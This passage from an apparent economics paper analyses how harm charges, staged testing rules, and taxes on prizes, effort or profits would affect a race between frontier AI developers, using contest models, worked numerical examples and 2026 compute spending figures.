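| Both test first | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| It releases early and the rival tests | 3.05 | 1.40 | −0.25 |
| It tests and the rival releases early | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both release early | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

At $10 billion, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both release early and end up with $1.75 billion each, when they could have had $2.25 billion each if both had tested. At $13 billion, each firm will do what it expects its rival to do. At $16 billion, testing is better regardless of what the rival does.

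The first change comes at a charge of about $11.5 billion and the second at about $14.7 billion. Two firms that coordinated would start testing at $8.2 billion, so the charge needed to guarantee testing is about 80% higher when they compete.

When the charge is between $11.5 billion and $14.7 billion, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm prefers to test if its rival tests and to release early if its rival does. A government could set the charge at $15 billion until both firms tested and then lower it to $12 billion. It couldn't remove the charge, because below $11.5 billion a firm gains by releasing early even if its rival waits.

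The result also depends on the firms splitting the charge when both release unsafe systems. If each had to pay the full amount instead, releasing alongside a rival would be much less attractive. There would be no range of charges in which fear alone keeps the race going, and both firms would test at any charge above $11.5 billion. The government would then collect twice as much when both systems failed, which courts might find hard to justify.

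This range resembles the intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. In the model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also bore some of society's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race. A harm charge would make firms bear some of those losses.

### How much the lead is worth

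In the example, the charge that guarantees testing is proportional to k, the share of the market that the first mover keeps. It is $14.7 billion at a 90% share and $9.8 billion at 60%. Correlation between the two firms' risks also raises the charge needed. If the risks were independent, $11.1 billion would be enough at a 90% share. Firms that build their systems with the same methods are therefore more likely to race, because each can be more confident that its rival will have a working product whenever it has one itself.

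Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its product. A lab with better AI models in-house can use them to build the next generation faster. Customers also find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. These reasons don't determine the value of k, and Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright arguing that the data advantage may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping.

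*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two developers who can release at any date. Waiting improves the AI model and reduces the harm it does, but the first to release takes a larger share of the market. Qi's example has a discount rate of 10%. If that is a yearly rate, a developer without rivals would release after 29 months. A developer with a rival would release after less than five months if the first mover's share were 70%. By the same formula, it would release after nearly nine months with a 60% share for the first mover, and after one month with a 90% share.

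Qi then adds a tax equal to the harm. The tax delays release from before month five to about month nine, but the best date for society is month 32. Qi estimates that the tax closes 54% of the welfare gap and that a minimum quality standard would close the rest.

The 54% is not reliable. Qi assumes that both developers release at the early date, but with these payoffs the second one would do better to wait until month 29 and accept 30% of the market. Qi also scales the tax by market share. Charging each developer for all the harm done by its own release would delay the early release to about month 10, still far from month 32. The more reliable finding is that the tax helps, but the leader still releases long before it should.

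Qi counts as evidence for the model the frontier releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 12 and 24 November 2025. This looks like developers reacting to one another, but they might also have been following similar development schedules. A cluster of releases is also not quite what the model predicts, because its second developer would prefer to wait.

### Setting the charge, then shrinking the lead

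Choi and colleagues propose two steps. The first sets the charge so that the two firms' joint interest matches society's. The second aligns each firm's own interest with that joint interest.

For the first step, let C be the benefit to users for each dollar of the firm's profit, and D the total damage from an unsafe system. If the system is safe, the firm gains 1 and society gains 1 + C. If it is unsafe, the firm loses L and society loses D. The two make the same decisions when the ratio of loss to gain is the same for both, which gives

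L = D/(1 + C)

This charge is lower than the damage because the firm doesn't collect the users' benefit. Charging a monopolist a launch fee equal to the full expected damage was a problem for the same reason.

The first step may not be enough, and neither may Pigou's full rate, which charges firms for all the damage. Suppose users gain $2 billion for every $10 billion of profit, and an unsafe system does $12 billion of damage. The right charge is then $10 billion, the damage minus the users' gain. In the example above, testing at that charge would be better for the two firms together and for society, but both firms release without testing. Charging the full $12 billion only gets each firm to test if it expects the other to test. If users gained $10 billion and the damage were $20 billion, the right charge would still be $10 billion, but the full rate would stop the race.

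A government might overcharge as a precaution. This has no downside when tests are perfect, since firms that test never release an unsafe system. When tests miss some unsafe systems, a system that passes may still be unsafe, and too high a charge can stop a firm from releasing a system that society would want.

The second step is to reduce the value of being ahead. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Taxing the winner's gains would also make being first less valuable, and Tan argues that sharing the prize would have a similar effect.

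Open-weight releases do not fit well with the model's assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Choi and colleagues also accept that governments may have little influence over k or ρ, and say that in that case direct rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

### Too little early release

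When tests are imperfect, firms can instead release too late. Releasing a system then reveals more about its safety than testing it does, and if the firms' risks are closely correlated, a rival can learn from the release without releasing its own system.

Consider a case where λ is still 0.55 and ρ and δ are still 1, but the first mover keeps only 60% of the market, tests catch three unsafe systems in four, and the charge is $12 billion. If both firms release early, each expects $1.2 billion. If only one does, it expects $0.6 billion and its rival expects $1.8 billion, because the rival sees whether the first system is safe before risking its own. If both wait, each expects $0.8 billion. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, and each expects $0.4 billion less than if both had released early. If $12 billion is the right charge by the formula above, society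 loses too.

At $11 billion, one firm would release and the other would watch. This is as good for the pair as releasing together, because one release reveals everything. Raising the amount to slow the firms down would therefore make them too cautious.

The firms would do even better by sharing their test results. With ρ = 1, one failed test would be enough to reject both systems, and an unsafe system would pass only if both tests missed the problem. Each firm would then expect about $2 billion from waiting, more than if both released early. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful if the firms use the same methods.

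The level of risk determines whether firms are more likely to release early too often or too rarely. Choi and colleagues work through the case where the charge equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. When the chance that a system is unsafe is just above 50%, firms tend to race. As the risk rises, they tend to release early too rarely, and above about 73% no firm releases early, whether or not the firms compete.

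Catastrophic harm mostly rules out the second mistake. When the damage is large enough, society does best if neither firm releases before testing, as long as the later period doesn't count for much more than the first. Learning from real use is valuable when the worst outcome is a faulty product that a firm can pull from the market.

### When developers don't believe in the risk

The analysis so far assumes that developers and the government agree on the risk, λ. A charge due after the damage affects a developer's decision only through its own estimate of that risk, so a developer that thinks its system is safe will mostly ignore the charge. In the example with perfect tests and a 90% share for the first mover, the charge that guarantees testing is $18 billion × (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is now the developers' estimate of the risk.

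| Risk the developers believe in | Charge after harm needed to guarantee testing |
|---|---|
| 55% | $14.7bn |
| 10% | $162bn |
| 1% | $1.8tn |

A developer worth $500 billion could not pay the last of these, and it would know that when it decided to release.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this disagreement in a model with one developer. They start from the fact that people who know the technology well hold very different views of its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has called such fears overblown.

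In the model, the developer can release its system in the first period to everyone, or only to a limited group of users as a beta test. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but it exposes more people to harm. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release or withdraw the system.

A tax equal to the damage that actually occurs leads to the best outcome if the developer and society agree about the risks, in line with Pigou's rule. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller tax bill than society does and releases too much. The tax also fails if the developer can't pay more than its revenue, even when everyone agrees about the risks.

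The government could instead collect the tax before release, based on its own estimate of the expected damage. In the race example, an up-front charge of $18 billion on untested releases, split between the firms if both release early, would make both firms test even if they were certain that their systems were safe. The charge can do this because the developers' gains from early release are limited, whatever they believe about the danger.

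An up-front tax is worse at getting the size of a test right. A developer that expects its system to pass values the test more, because passing lets it sell to everyone, so it tests on too many people. Suppose one developer thinks its system has a 90% chance of passing and another, with the same kind of system, thinks the chance is 50%. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, as it can in this model, the first developer will test on 3.2 times as many people as the second at the same tax rate, so no single rate suits both.

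The government could fix this by charging each developer according to its beliefs. But it can't observe those beliefs, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are in order to pay less.

### Test, then approve

Their alternative has two stages:

1. If the government expects little harm, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test with a maximum number of users.
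2. After seeing the results, it either approves a wider release or requires the developer to withdraw the system.

The government doesn't need to know what a developer believes to limit how many people it can test on. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows and stops there. The limit leads to the best outcome in the model, and it still works when developers can't pay for all the damage they cause.

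A tax at a constant rate per user, which is how economists usually model corrective taxes, fails. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could have the same effect as the rule by taking all the revenue, and more if necessary, from any developer that chose a different number of users. A steep charge on untested release, like the $18 billion one, is likewise close to a ban.

Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms try new products on a limited number of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted this approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026. No regulator required it, which fits their finding that a developer will test voluntarily if it expects to suffer enough from the harm. They also find that an unregulated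 developer tests on too many people.

Two racing firms could both welcome a rule that required testing. In the example with the $10 billion charge, each firm earns $1.75 billion in the race and would earn $2.25 billion if both had to test. However, Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period can be worse than no policy if developers have to stop improving a model once they announce it, because they then announce it earlier to keep their place in the queue. A rule that depends on test results does not have this problem.

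The two-stage rule also has weaknesses. It relies on the government's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so a government that overestimates the danger would hold back useful systems, and one that underestimates it would approve harmful ones. A developer more worried than the government might test on fewer people than the limit, a case the model rules out by assumption. The rule also assumes that the government can reverse a release. When it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule reduces to a single decision to allow the release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. For a system that might escape human control, the government would have to make that decision without a trial on users, using a very uncertain estimate of the risk.

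## Taxing the prize or taxing the effort

Harm charges and testing rules leave the prize for winning as large as before. To slow the race, a government could tax that prize or tax effort, meaning the compute, researchers and other resources that developers use to compete. In the standard model of a contest, the two taxes slow the race equally, and an ordinary tax on profits may not slow it at all.

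### Four developers and one prize

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of contests in 1980. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a developer that accounts for 30% of the spending has a 30% chance of winning. Nobody gets their spending back. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, note that economists often use the model for lobbying, legal disputes and sport.

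Let V be the prize, x a developer's own spending and y its rivals' combined spending. The developer's expected profit is

V × x/(x + y) − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It keeps spending until that dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

V × y/(x + y)² = 1

If there are n identical developers, y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, and four rivals each spend three-sixteenths. For a hypothetical prize of $1,000 billion, each of the four spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each has a one in four chance of winning, worth $250 billion, and so expects a profit of $62.5 billion.

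Konrad (2007), in *Strategy in Contests*, gives a more general version in which a number r sets how strongly spending decides the winner. r plays the same role as β in Jensen and colleagues' race model. Each developer spends r times as much as in the simpler version, but a tax on the prize or on effort cuts effort by the same percentage whatever r is.

### Four ways to tax the same race

The table shows what happens to the four developers under different taxes, in billions of dollars.

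| Tax | Real effort per developer | Expected profit per developer | Expected tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 25% on effort | 150 | 62.5 | 150 |
| 20% on the prize | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 20% on profits, losses fully relieved | 187.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% on profits, only the winner can deduct | 164.4 | 43.8 | 167.1 |

**Effort tax.** Each dollar of effort now costs $1.25. A developer's chance of winning still depends only on its share, so it chooses the same outlay as before, $187.5 billion. That outlay buys only $150 billion of compute and researchers, and the treasury gets the rest. The developers are no poorer, because each pays out what it always did and wins as often as it always did. The government collects $150 billion that they would otherwise have spent on outdoing one another. (Some of that research would have been useful to other people, which the model leaves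 out.)

Under the prize tax, the winner keeps $800 billion, so each developer competes as if that were the whole prize and spends $150 billion. Real effort is the same as under the effort tax because multiplying by 0.8 is the same as dividing by 1.25. But the developers expect to keep $200 billion in total, compared with $250 billion under the effort tax, so they should prefer the effort tax.

**Profits tax with full relief.** If a developer can deduct everything it spends, and the government pays it 20% of any loss, its expected profit becomes

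0.8 × (V × x/(x + y) − x)

The tax multiplies each developer's profit or loss by 0.8, so whatever spending was best before is still best. The government is in effect a partner with a 20% share in every developer. It takes $162.5 billion from the winner and pays $37.5 billion to each of the three losers. A 90% tax would have no effect on the race either. Public finance economists have long known this about cash-flow taxes, which let a firm deduct all its spending at once. *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited* (Boadway, Sato and Tremblay, 2016) lists the conditions for this result, which are full relief for losses, firms that don't mind risk, and no other distortions.

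**Profits tax when only the winner can deduct.** The economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad studied this case in 1999, and Chowdhury and Sheremeta restate it for two rivals. The winner keeps 1 − t of its profit, where t is the tax rate, and a loser bears its whole cost. With n rivals, each spends

x = V(1 − t)(n − 1)/(n² − t(2n − 1))

With four rivals and a 20% tax, effort is about $164 billion, 12% less than without the tax. It doesn't fall by the full 20% because each extra dollar a developer spends also gives it a larger deduction if it wins. Chowdhury and Sheremeta show that rivals behave as they would in an untaxed contest where the prize grew with the winner's own spending. The reduction is 6% with two rivals and approaches 20% as the number of rivals grows, because each is then less likely to win and get the deduction.

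Glazer and Konrad studied when a tax on a contest raises money without reducing effort. A profits tax with full relief does so, and *Carrots and sticks* (Minchuk and Sela, 2024) reports other cases. Such taxes are useful to a finance ministry, but a government that hopes to slow a race has to avoid them, which means refusing the deductions that tax experts usually recommend.

The closest practical version of a prize tax is a tax on revenue with no deduction for the cost of the race. It would make tokens more expensive, so Buchanan's objection to taxing firms with market power would apply again.

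### When the biggest spender always wins

In Tullock's contest, a developer that outspends its rivals can still lose, whereas in an all-pay auction the biggest spender always wins. Konrad explains that rivals in an all-pay auction can't settle on fixed amounts, because a predictable amount is easy to beat, so each picks its spending at random. Two equal rivals would each spend anything from nothing to the full $1,000 billion, and $500 billion on average, which leaves each with an expected profit of zero.

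A 20% prize tax cuts a developer's average spending to $400 billion, and so does a 25% effort tax. A profits tax with full relief again leaves spending unchanged. If only the winner can deduct its spending, the average falls to $463 billion, but the most a developer might spend is still $1,000 billion, because a developer that spends that much is sure to win and get the deduction.

Minchuk and Sela find the same pattern when each contestant knows only its own value for the prize. Suppose two contestants each value the prize somewhere between zero and $1,000 billion, and the government taxes the winner's profit at 20%. A contestant that values the prize at $500 billion cuts its spending from $125 billion to $111 billion, while one that values it at $1,000 billion spends $500 billion with or without the tax. The tax therefore reduces spending by moderately interested contestants but not by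 the most interested, which is close to the opposite of what a government worried about a race would want.

An uneven tax can speed up the race. Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, study two rivals with different stakes. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 billion to the leader and $500 billion to the follower. In an all-pay auction, the leader spends $250 billion on average and the follower $125 billion. A 40% prize tax on the leader alone doesn't change the leader's average spending, which depends on the follower's stake. The follower now has a better chance of winning, so its average spending rises to $208 billion, and total spending rises by more than a fifth. In Tullock's contest, the same tax would cut the total from $333 billion to $273 billion.

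AI development is probably closer to Tullock's contest, because the largest budget does not reliably produce the best model. But the two contests give opposite results, so taxing only one of the leaders would be risky.

### A tax that rises with the danger

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) contains an early proposal to tax the winner of an AI race. The winner would pay a low rate if its system was friendly to human interests and up to 100% if it was not.

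In this contest, every team may fail. A team's chance of building AGI is a × x/(b + x + y), where x is its investment, y is its rivals' investment, a is the best chance its technology allows, and b measures how hard the problem is. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as large as possible without expecting to lose money. As a result, only the most competitive team invests, unless several tie for first.

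Suppose a is 0.8, b is $200 billion and the prize is again $1,000 billion. Without a tax, the team invests $600 billion and has a 60% chance of success. If it expects a 20% tax, it invests $440 billion and its chance falls to 55%. If it expects a 75% tax, it invests nothing. A given tax cuts investment by a larger percentage here than in Tullock's contest, because the team must overcome the difficulty of the problem before its spending brings in much.

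But teams in the model don't choose how friendly their systems are, so the model shows that the tax reduces investment, not that it makes the result safer. A real developer might well work on safety to get a lower rate. The tax would then act as a harm charge on the winner, and would be just as hard to collect after a catastrophe.

Naudé and Dimitri also recommend that governments use public procurement to offer second prizes for useful systems short of AGI. In their model, these prizes raise investment, while the tax lowers it. They argue that a higher cost of competing would keep the number of teams small, but they accept that second prizes also make AGI more likely. A government would seem to have little reason to adopt both policies unless it taxed private AGI heavily and bought a safer version itself, which is roughly what they suggest.

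### What each tax does to safety

A tax on all compute makes safety work more expensive, so it can increase or reduce safety. A prize tax seems to avoid this problem because it shrinks the reward for speed without changing the loss from a disaster, which should make caution more attractive.

The earlier toy race, in which every firm loses as much in a disaster as the winner stands to gain, confirms this. The table adds a 20% prize tax to that race and shows the risk of disaster.

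| Firms | No tax | Tax that halves every firm's resources | 20% prize tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

Unlike the resource tax, the prize tax lowers the risk in every row, but it hardly slows the race. With five firms, AGI arrives about two months later than it would without the tax.

The result depends on the developer losing something besides the prize in a disaster. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if a developer that causes a disaster loses only its chance at the prize, cutting the prize by 20% has exactly the same effect as raising the price of all compute by 25%, because both leave the developer with the same ratio of reward to cost. The prize tax therefore does harm wherever the equivalent compute tax does. With two developers and θ = 0.5, for example, either tax lowers each developer's chance of avoiding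 a disaster from 90% to 89.6%.

If a disaster also makes the developer lose an amount equal to the untaxed prize, the compute tax lowers the chance to 89.7% and the prize tax raises it to 90.2%. The changes are tiny and all the parameters are guesses, but the direction makes sense. A prize tax works better on developers that have something else to lose, and a harm charge would give them more to lose, so the prize tax and the harm charge complement each other.

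### Will the winner ever pay?

Developers pay an effort tax while they compete, but the winner pays a prize tax only after the race. By then, the winner may be the richest company in history and could lobby for repeal or threaten to move.

Developers will anticipate this. If they expect a 20% prize tax to have a one in four chance of surviving, they treat it as a 5% tax, and each of the four spends $178 billion instead of $150 billion. A prize tax is thus least credible when a single winner would hold enormous power, which is also when the tax matters most.

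*Corporate Lobbying and Commitment Failure in Capital Taxation* (2002) analyses governments that can't bind themselves to a tax policy and firms whose investments can't be reversed. It finds that industries that rely more on sunk capital lobby harder and usually win more tax breaks, but still invest less in the long run than more flexible industries. AI developers' spending on training runs is almost entirely sunk.

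That second finding matters because a government can also break its word in the other direction, by imposing a prize tax it never announced. It might do so because once a developer has won, its spending is in the past, and a tax on its gains no longer discourages anything. If developers expect this, they slow down a little before any law exists. Their expectations about future taxes affect the race more than the current tax rate does.

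### Deductions and losses under current law

American tax law is fairly close to the neutral profits tax for only some developers. Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct spending on domestic research, and on equipment such as chips, in the year they pay for it. A company that makes a loss gets no cash from the government, but it can carry the loss forward indefinitely to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. The federal research tax credit does the opposite of an effort tax by subsidizing research.

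Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, so they can deduct the cost of the race from those profits immediately, whether or not they win. A developer with no other business gets tax relief only if it later makes a profit. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, writes that even the labs' internal forecasts show no real profits for another three or four years.

In the earlier example of four developers facing a 20% profits tax, two might have other profits to deduct their spending from, while the other two can deduct it only if they win. The first two would then increase their effort from $187.5 billion each to about $212 billion, and the other two would cut theirs to about $134 billion. Total effort would fall by less than 8%, and each developer with other profits would have a 31% chance of winning, against 19% for each of the others. Katz and Rosenberg (2000), in *Some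 Implications of Corporate Taxation for Rent-Seeking Activity*, similarly found that corporate taxes reduce lobbying considerably but favour established firms, and that tax rules may shut new firms out altogether.

Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a contest in which entrepreneurs borrow to pay for research and default if they lose, so only the winner bears its own costs. With four such rivals and lenders that don't charge for the risk of default, each would spend about $429 billion, for a total of over $1,700 billion, far more than the prize is worth. The winner could repay its loan, but the lenders would lose the nearly $1,300 billion that the other three had borrowed. A profits tax on the winner would not change these developers' effort, even without relief for losses, because they never bear any losses. A prize tax would still cut their effort by a fifth.

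This is an extreme case, because real lenders charge for risk and AI developers have raised much of their money from shareholders, who lose their investment if the company fails. It still suggests that a government worried about a race should consider who pays when a developer fails, as well as the tax rate.

### Windfall clauses

Developers could also promise voluntarily to share the prize. In 2020, researchers linked to Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. One threshold they discussed was profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year today.

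The proposal was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, but it would affect the race as a prize tax does. Its threshold is so high that a developer expecting to earn a few tens of billions a year could ignore it. It would matter only to developers racing for something close to control of the economy.

A developer that signed alone would lose about half its chance of winning. Suppose one of the four promises away 20% of the prize and the others promise nothing. Its effort drops to $83 billion and its chance of winning falls from 25% to 12%. The other three raise their effort to $208 billion each, since they face a weaker rival. Total effort falls by only 6%, compared with 20% if all four had signed. This may explain why no leading developer has been quick to sign one.

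The strength of the clause also depends on who spends the money. If it went to the developer's own foundation, and the founders valued a donated dollar half as much as one they kept, a 20% clause would work like a 10% tax.

OpenAI tried something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, after investors had put in far larger sums. A promise that a company can renegotiate with its own investors is weaker than a tax, and the company is most likely to renegotiate when the prize starts to look attainable.

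### One winner or several?

Naudé and Dimitri assume that the owner of the first AGI would take everything, because it could use the AGI to stop anyone else from building another. Many investors seem to expect a smaller but still very large prize. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, says lab heads commonly believe that the first to reach AGI will capture roughly the value of all white-collar wages, about $30 trillion a year worldwide. SpaceX, which owns xAI, estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion in its stock market filing.

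Graylin thinks this prize is illusory. Chinese labs can train models for a tenth of the American cost and give them away. Most customers need cheap, adequate models more than the best one, so competition will pass the gains to the companies that use AI and then to their customers. Graylin compares the labs racing for the prize to Cisco, which was right about the internet, but whose shares lost more than 86% of their value after 2000 and didn't recover until December 2025.

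The Cisco comparison is weaker than it looks because, although investors overpaid, Cisco did win something: its revenue kept growing and it remained a leading company. Graylin also cites a study, co-written by Graylin, of 51 companies' AI projects, in which the best way of organizing the work gave a median productivity gain of 71%. That figure measures how much the users gained, and is little evidence of how much the labs could charge them for it.

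The market itself is better evidence on whether an early lead lasts. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI was the larger company for most of that time. Graylin attributes much of the growth to a temporary rush to deploy AI agents. Even so, such fast growth by a company that started well behind would be strange in a market where the first mover takes all. The price of a given level of capability has also fallen quickly, and free models trail the best ones by months.

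Evidence from today's market can't show whether a lead would last after AGI. If AI systems could do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months might grow instead of closing. The two sides disagree partly because they have different prizes in mind, one from selling today's products and the other from a system nobody has built.

Prize and effort taxes can work much the same way whether one developer wins the whole market or several share it. Suppose four developers split a market worth $1,000 billion in proportion to their spending. To a developer that doesn't mind risk, a certain 25% share is worth the same as a one in four chance of the whole market. Each therefore spends $187.5 billion, as it would if one winner took everything, and each tax has the same effect as in that case.

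An ordinary profits tax becomes neutral when developers share the market, even without relief for losses. Each developer receives $250 billion and spends $187.5 billion, so all of them make a profit and can deduct their costs. The tax slows the race less as the number of winners grows.

What drives the spending is the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner is sure to get $400 billion and each of the others $200 billion, however little they spend. The four developers are then competing only for the extra $200 billion, and each spends $37.5 billion. (Naudé and Dimitri's second prize had the opposite effect because a team had to invest to get it.)

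A government could aim its tax at the gap between the winner's receipts and the other developers'. A flat 20% tax on all receipts would raise $200 billion and cut each developer's effort from $37.5 billion to $30 billion. A 50% tax on receipts above $200 billion would raise only $100 billion, but it would halve the gap and cut each developer's effort to less than $19 billion. Only the winner would pay this tax, so the winner would have the strongest reason to get it repealed.

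## How strongly developers respond to a price

In the contest model, a 25% tax on effort cuts effort by a fifth. People who doubt that a tax would slow AI developers often answer that these companies would simply pay it. That can mean three different things:

- Developers ignore cost. They buy as much compute as before and pay the tax out of their own money.
- Developers pass the cost on. They raise their prices, and customers pay the tax.
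- Sellers of scarce inputs absorb the tax. Chip makers or power companies accept a lower price, and developers pay no more than before.

If developers ignored cost, no tax on effort would slow them. But if chip makers absorb a tax this year, the same tax could still slow the race in three years, because fewer chip factories would have opened by then.

### Motives that a tax can't reach

The usual reason for thinking that developers ignore cost is that they want more than money. The contest can include this. Let V be the money the winner receives, and let M be the non-monetary stake, which is the dollar value the winner puts on mission, prestige or national advantage. A tax can take part of V but none of M. With n identical developers, each spends

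(V + M)(n − 1)/n²

Suppose there are four developers, and V and M are both $1,000 billion. Without a tax, each developer spends $375 billion, twice what it would spend for the money alone. A 20% prize tax reduces the stake from $2,000 billion to $1,800 billion, and each developer then spends $337.5 billion. Spending falls by 10%, half as much as it would if money were the only prize.

Under a 25% effort tax, each developer still spends $375 billion, but that now buys only $300 billion of compute and researchers. Real effort falls by 20%, the same as when M is zero. The extra motive makes developers spend more but doesn't change how sensitive they are to price.

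In general, a prize tax at rate t cuts effort by a fraction t × V/(V + M). If M is four times V, even a tax that took all the money from winning would cut effort by only 20%.

A profits tax with full relief for losses was neutral when only money was at stake, but it now speeds up the race. At a 20% rate, the government pays a fifth of each developer's costs and takes a fifth of the money prize, but gets no share of M. Each developer therefore spends about $422 billion, 12.5% more than with no tax.

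So strong motives are not enough to make a developer ignore cost, but a minimum scale might be. A developer that thinks it needs a million chips to stay in the race will buy a million at any price that still makes staying in worthwhile, and none at a higher price.

### Passing the cost to customers

Passing a tax on and responding to it are compatible. In the earlier market with five Cournot sellers, a tax of $20 a unit raises the price by $16.67, so customers pay five-sixths of it. Sales still fall by a quarter, from 66.7 units to 50. (A monopolist in that market passes on only half of the tax.)

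How much a tax on tokens would reduce AI use depends on the customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, concludes that demand is inelastic overall: use changes proportionally less than price. Companies with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues estimate a somewhat higher elasticity, just above one, but this partly reflects customers switching between hosts of the same model, so the market as a whole presumably responds less.

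They also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens never reached 30%. A closed developer could probably pass on most of a modest tax without losing many customers to open-weight models. Both studies rely mainly on OpenRouter data, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Position* by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), which argues for more research on a token tax, lists pass-through among the questions economists have yet to model.

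A tax on research compute is harder to pass on, because it works like a fixed cost.

### When chips are in short supply

The law determines who sends the tax to the treasury, but who ends up poorer depends on how easily buyers and sellers can cut back on buying or selling. The side that can cut back less easily bears more of the tax, so the burden falls on a seller with a fixed stock.

Suppose developers together spend $600 billion a year on chips whatever the price, as contestants do. Chip makers can produce 20 million chips a year, and each costs $10,000 to make. The price settles at $30,000 per chip, because $600 billion then buys exactly 20 million chips.

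Now the government charges 25% on chip purchases. Developers still spend $600 billion, of which $120 billion is tax, and chip makers accept $24,000 a chip because that is far more than the $10,000 cost. Developers get the same 20 million chips at the same total price, so the tax does not reduce the compute they buy. The tax rate would have to exceed 200% before chip makers preferred to make fewer chips.

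Nvidia had a high margin of this kind in its 2025 financial year, when it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

Over several years, chip makers can build new factories. If a chip from a new factory costs $20,000 to make, including its share of the building, factories will open until the price before tax falls to $20,000. The table also shows a case in which chip makers hold the price below the level at which supply meets demand, so customers have to queue.

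| Situation | Chips a year | Developers pay per chip | Chip makers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply, no tax | 20 million | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Fixed supply, 25% tax | 20 million | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Fixed supply with a queue, no tax | 20 million | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Fixed supply with a queue, 25% tax | 20 million | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| After new factories open, no tax | 30 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
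| After new factories open, 25% tax | 24 million | $25,000 | $20,000 |

When there is a queue for chips, developers pay the whole tax and buy as many chips as before. The tax only shortens the queue, so an observer would wrongly conclude that developers ignore cost. Once factories can expand, the same tax cuts the number of chips by a fifth.

The owner of the scarce input also bears taxes on other inputs. If every chip needs a certain amount of power and chips are the bottleneck, a tax on electricity lowers what developers will pay for a chip. If grid connections are the bottleneck, the tax falls on the owner of the connections, who may be the developer.

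When supply is fixed, a tax that covers only some buyers shifts chips to the others. Suppose half of the $600 billion comes from frontier developers, who pay the 25% tax, and half from other buyers, who don't. Chip makers now receive $27,000 a chip from every buyer. Frontier developers get 8.9 million chips instead of 10 million, and the other buyers get 11.1 million. The taxed developers do slow down, but some of the buyers who get their chips may be untaxed rivals.

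Compute was scarce in 2026. On Microsoft's April earnings call, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that demand for its cloud services continued to exceed available capacity (Microsoft, 2026). But supply was not fixed for long, because the shortage of AI chips and memory was drawing investment into companies further up the supply chain (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). A compute tax in 2026 would therefore probably have taken money from chip and memory makers at first, and reduced compute only later.

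### What the companies spent in 2026

Five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is close to what the United States spends on defence. The table compares their October plans with the January plans for the four largest, taken from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

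| Company | January plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| SpaceX | – | up to $88bn |

These companies differ somewhat from the five frontier developers. Amazon and Microsoft mostly rent compute to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so a tax on their data centres would reach those two developers through the rent they pay. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI.

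The companies have promised far more for later years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total was for leases that had not yet started, some lasting 30 years.

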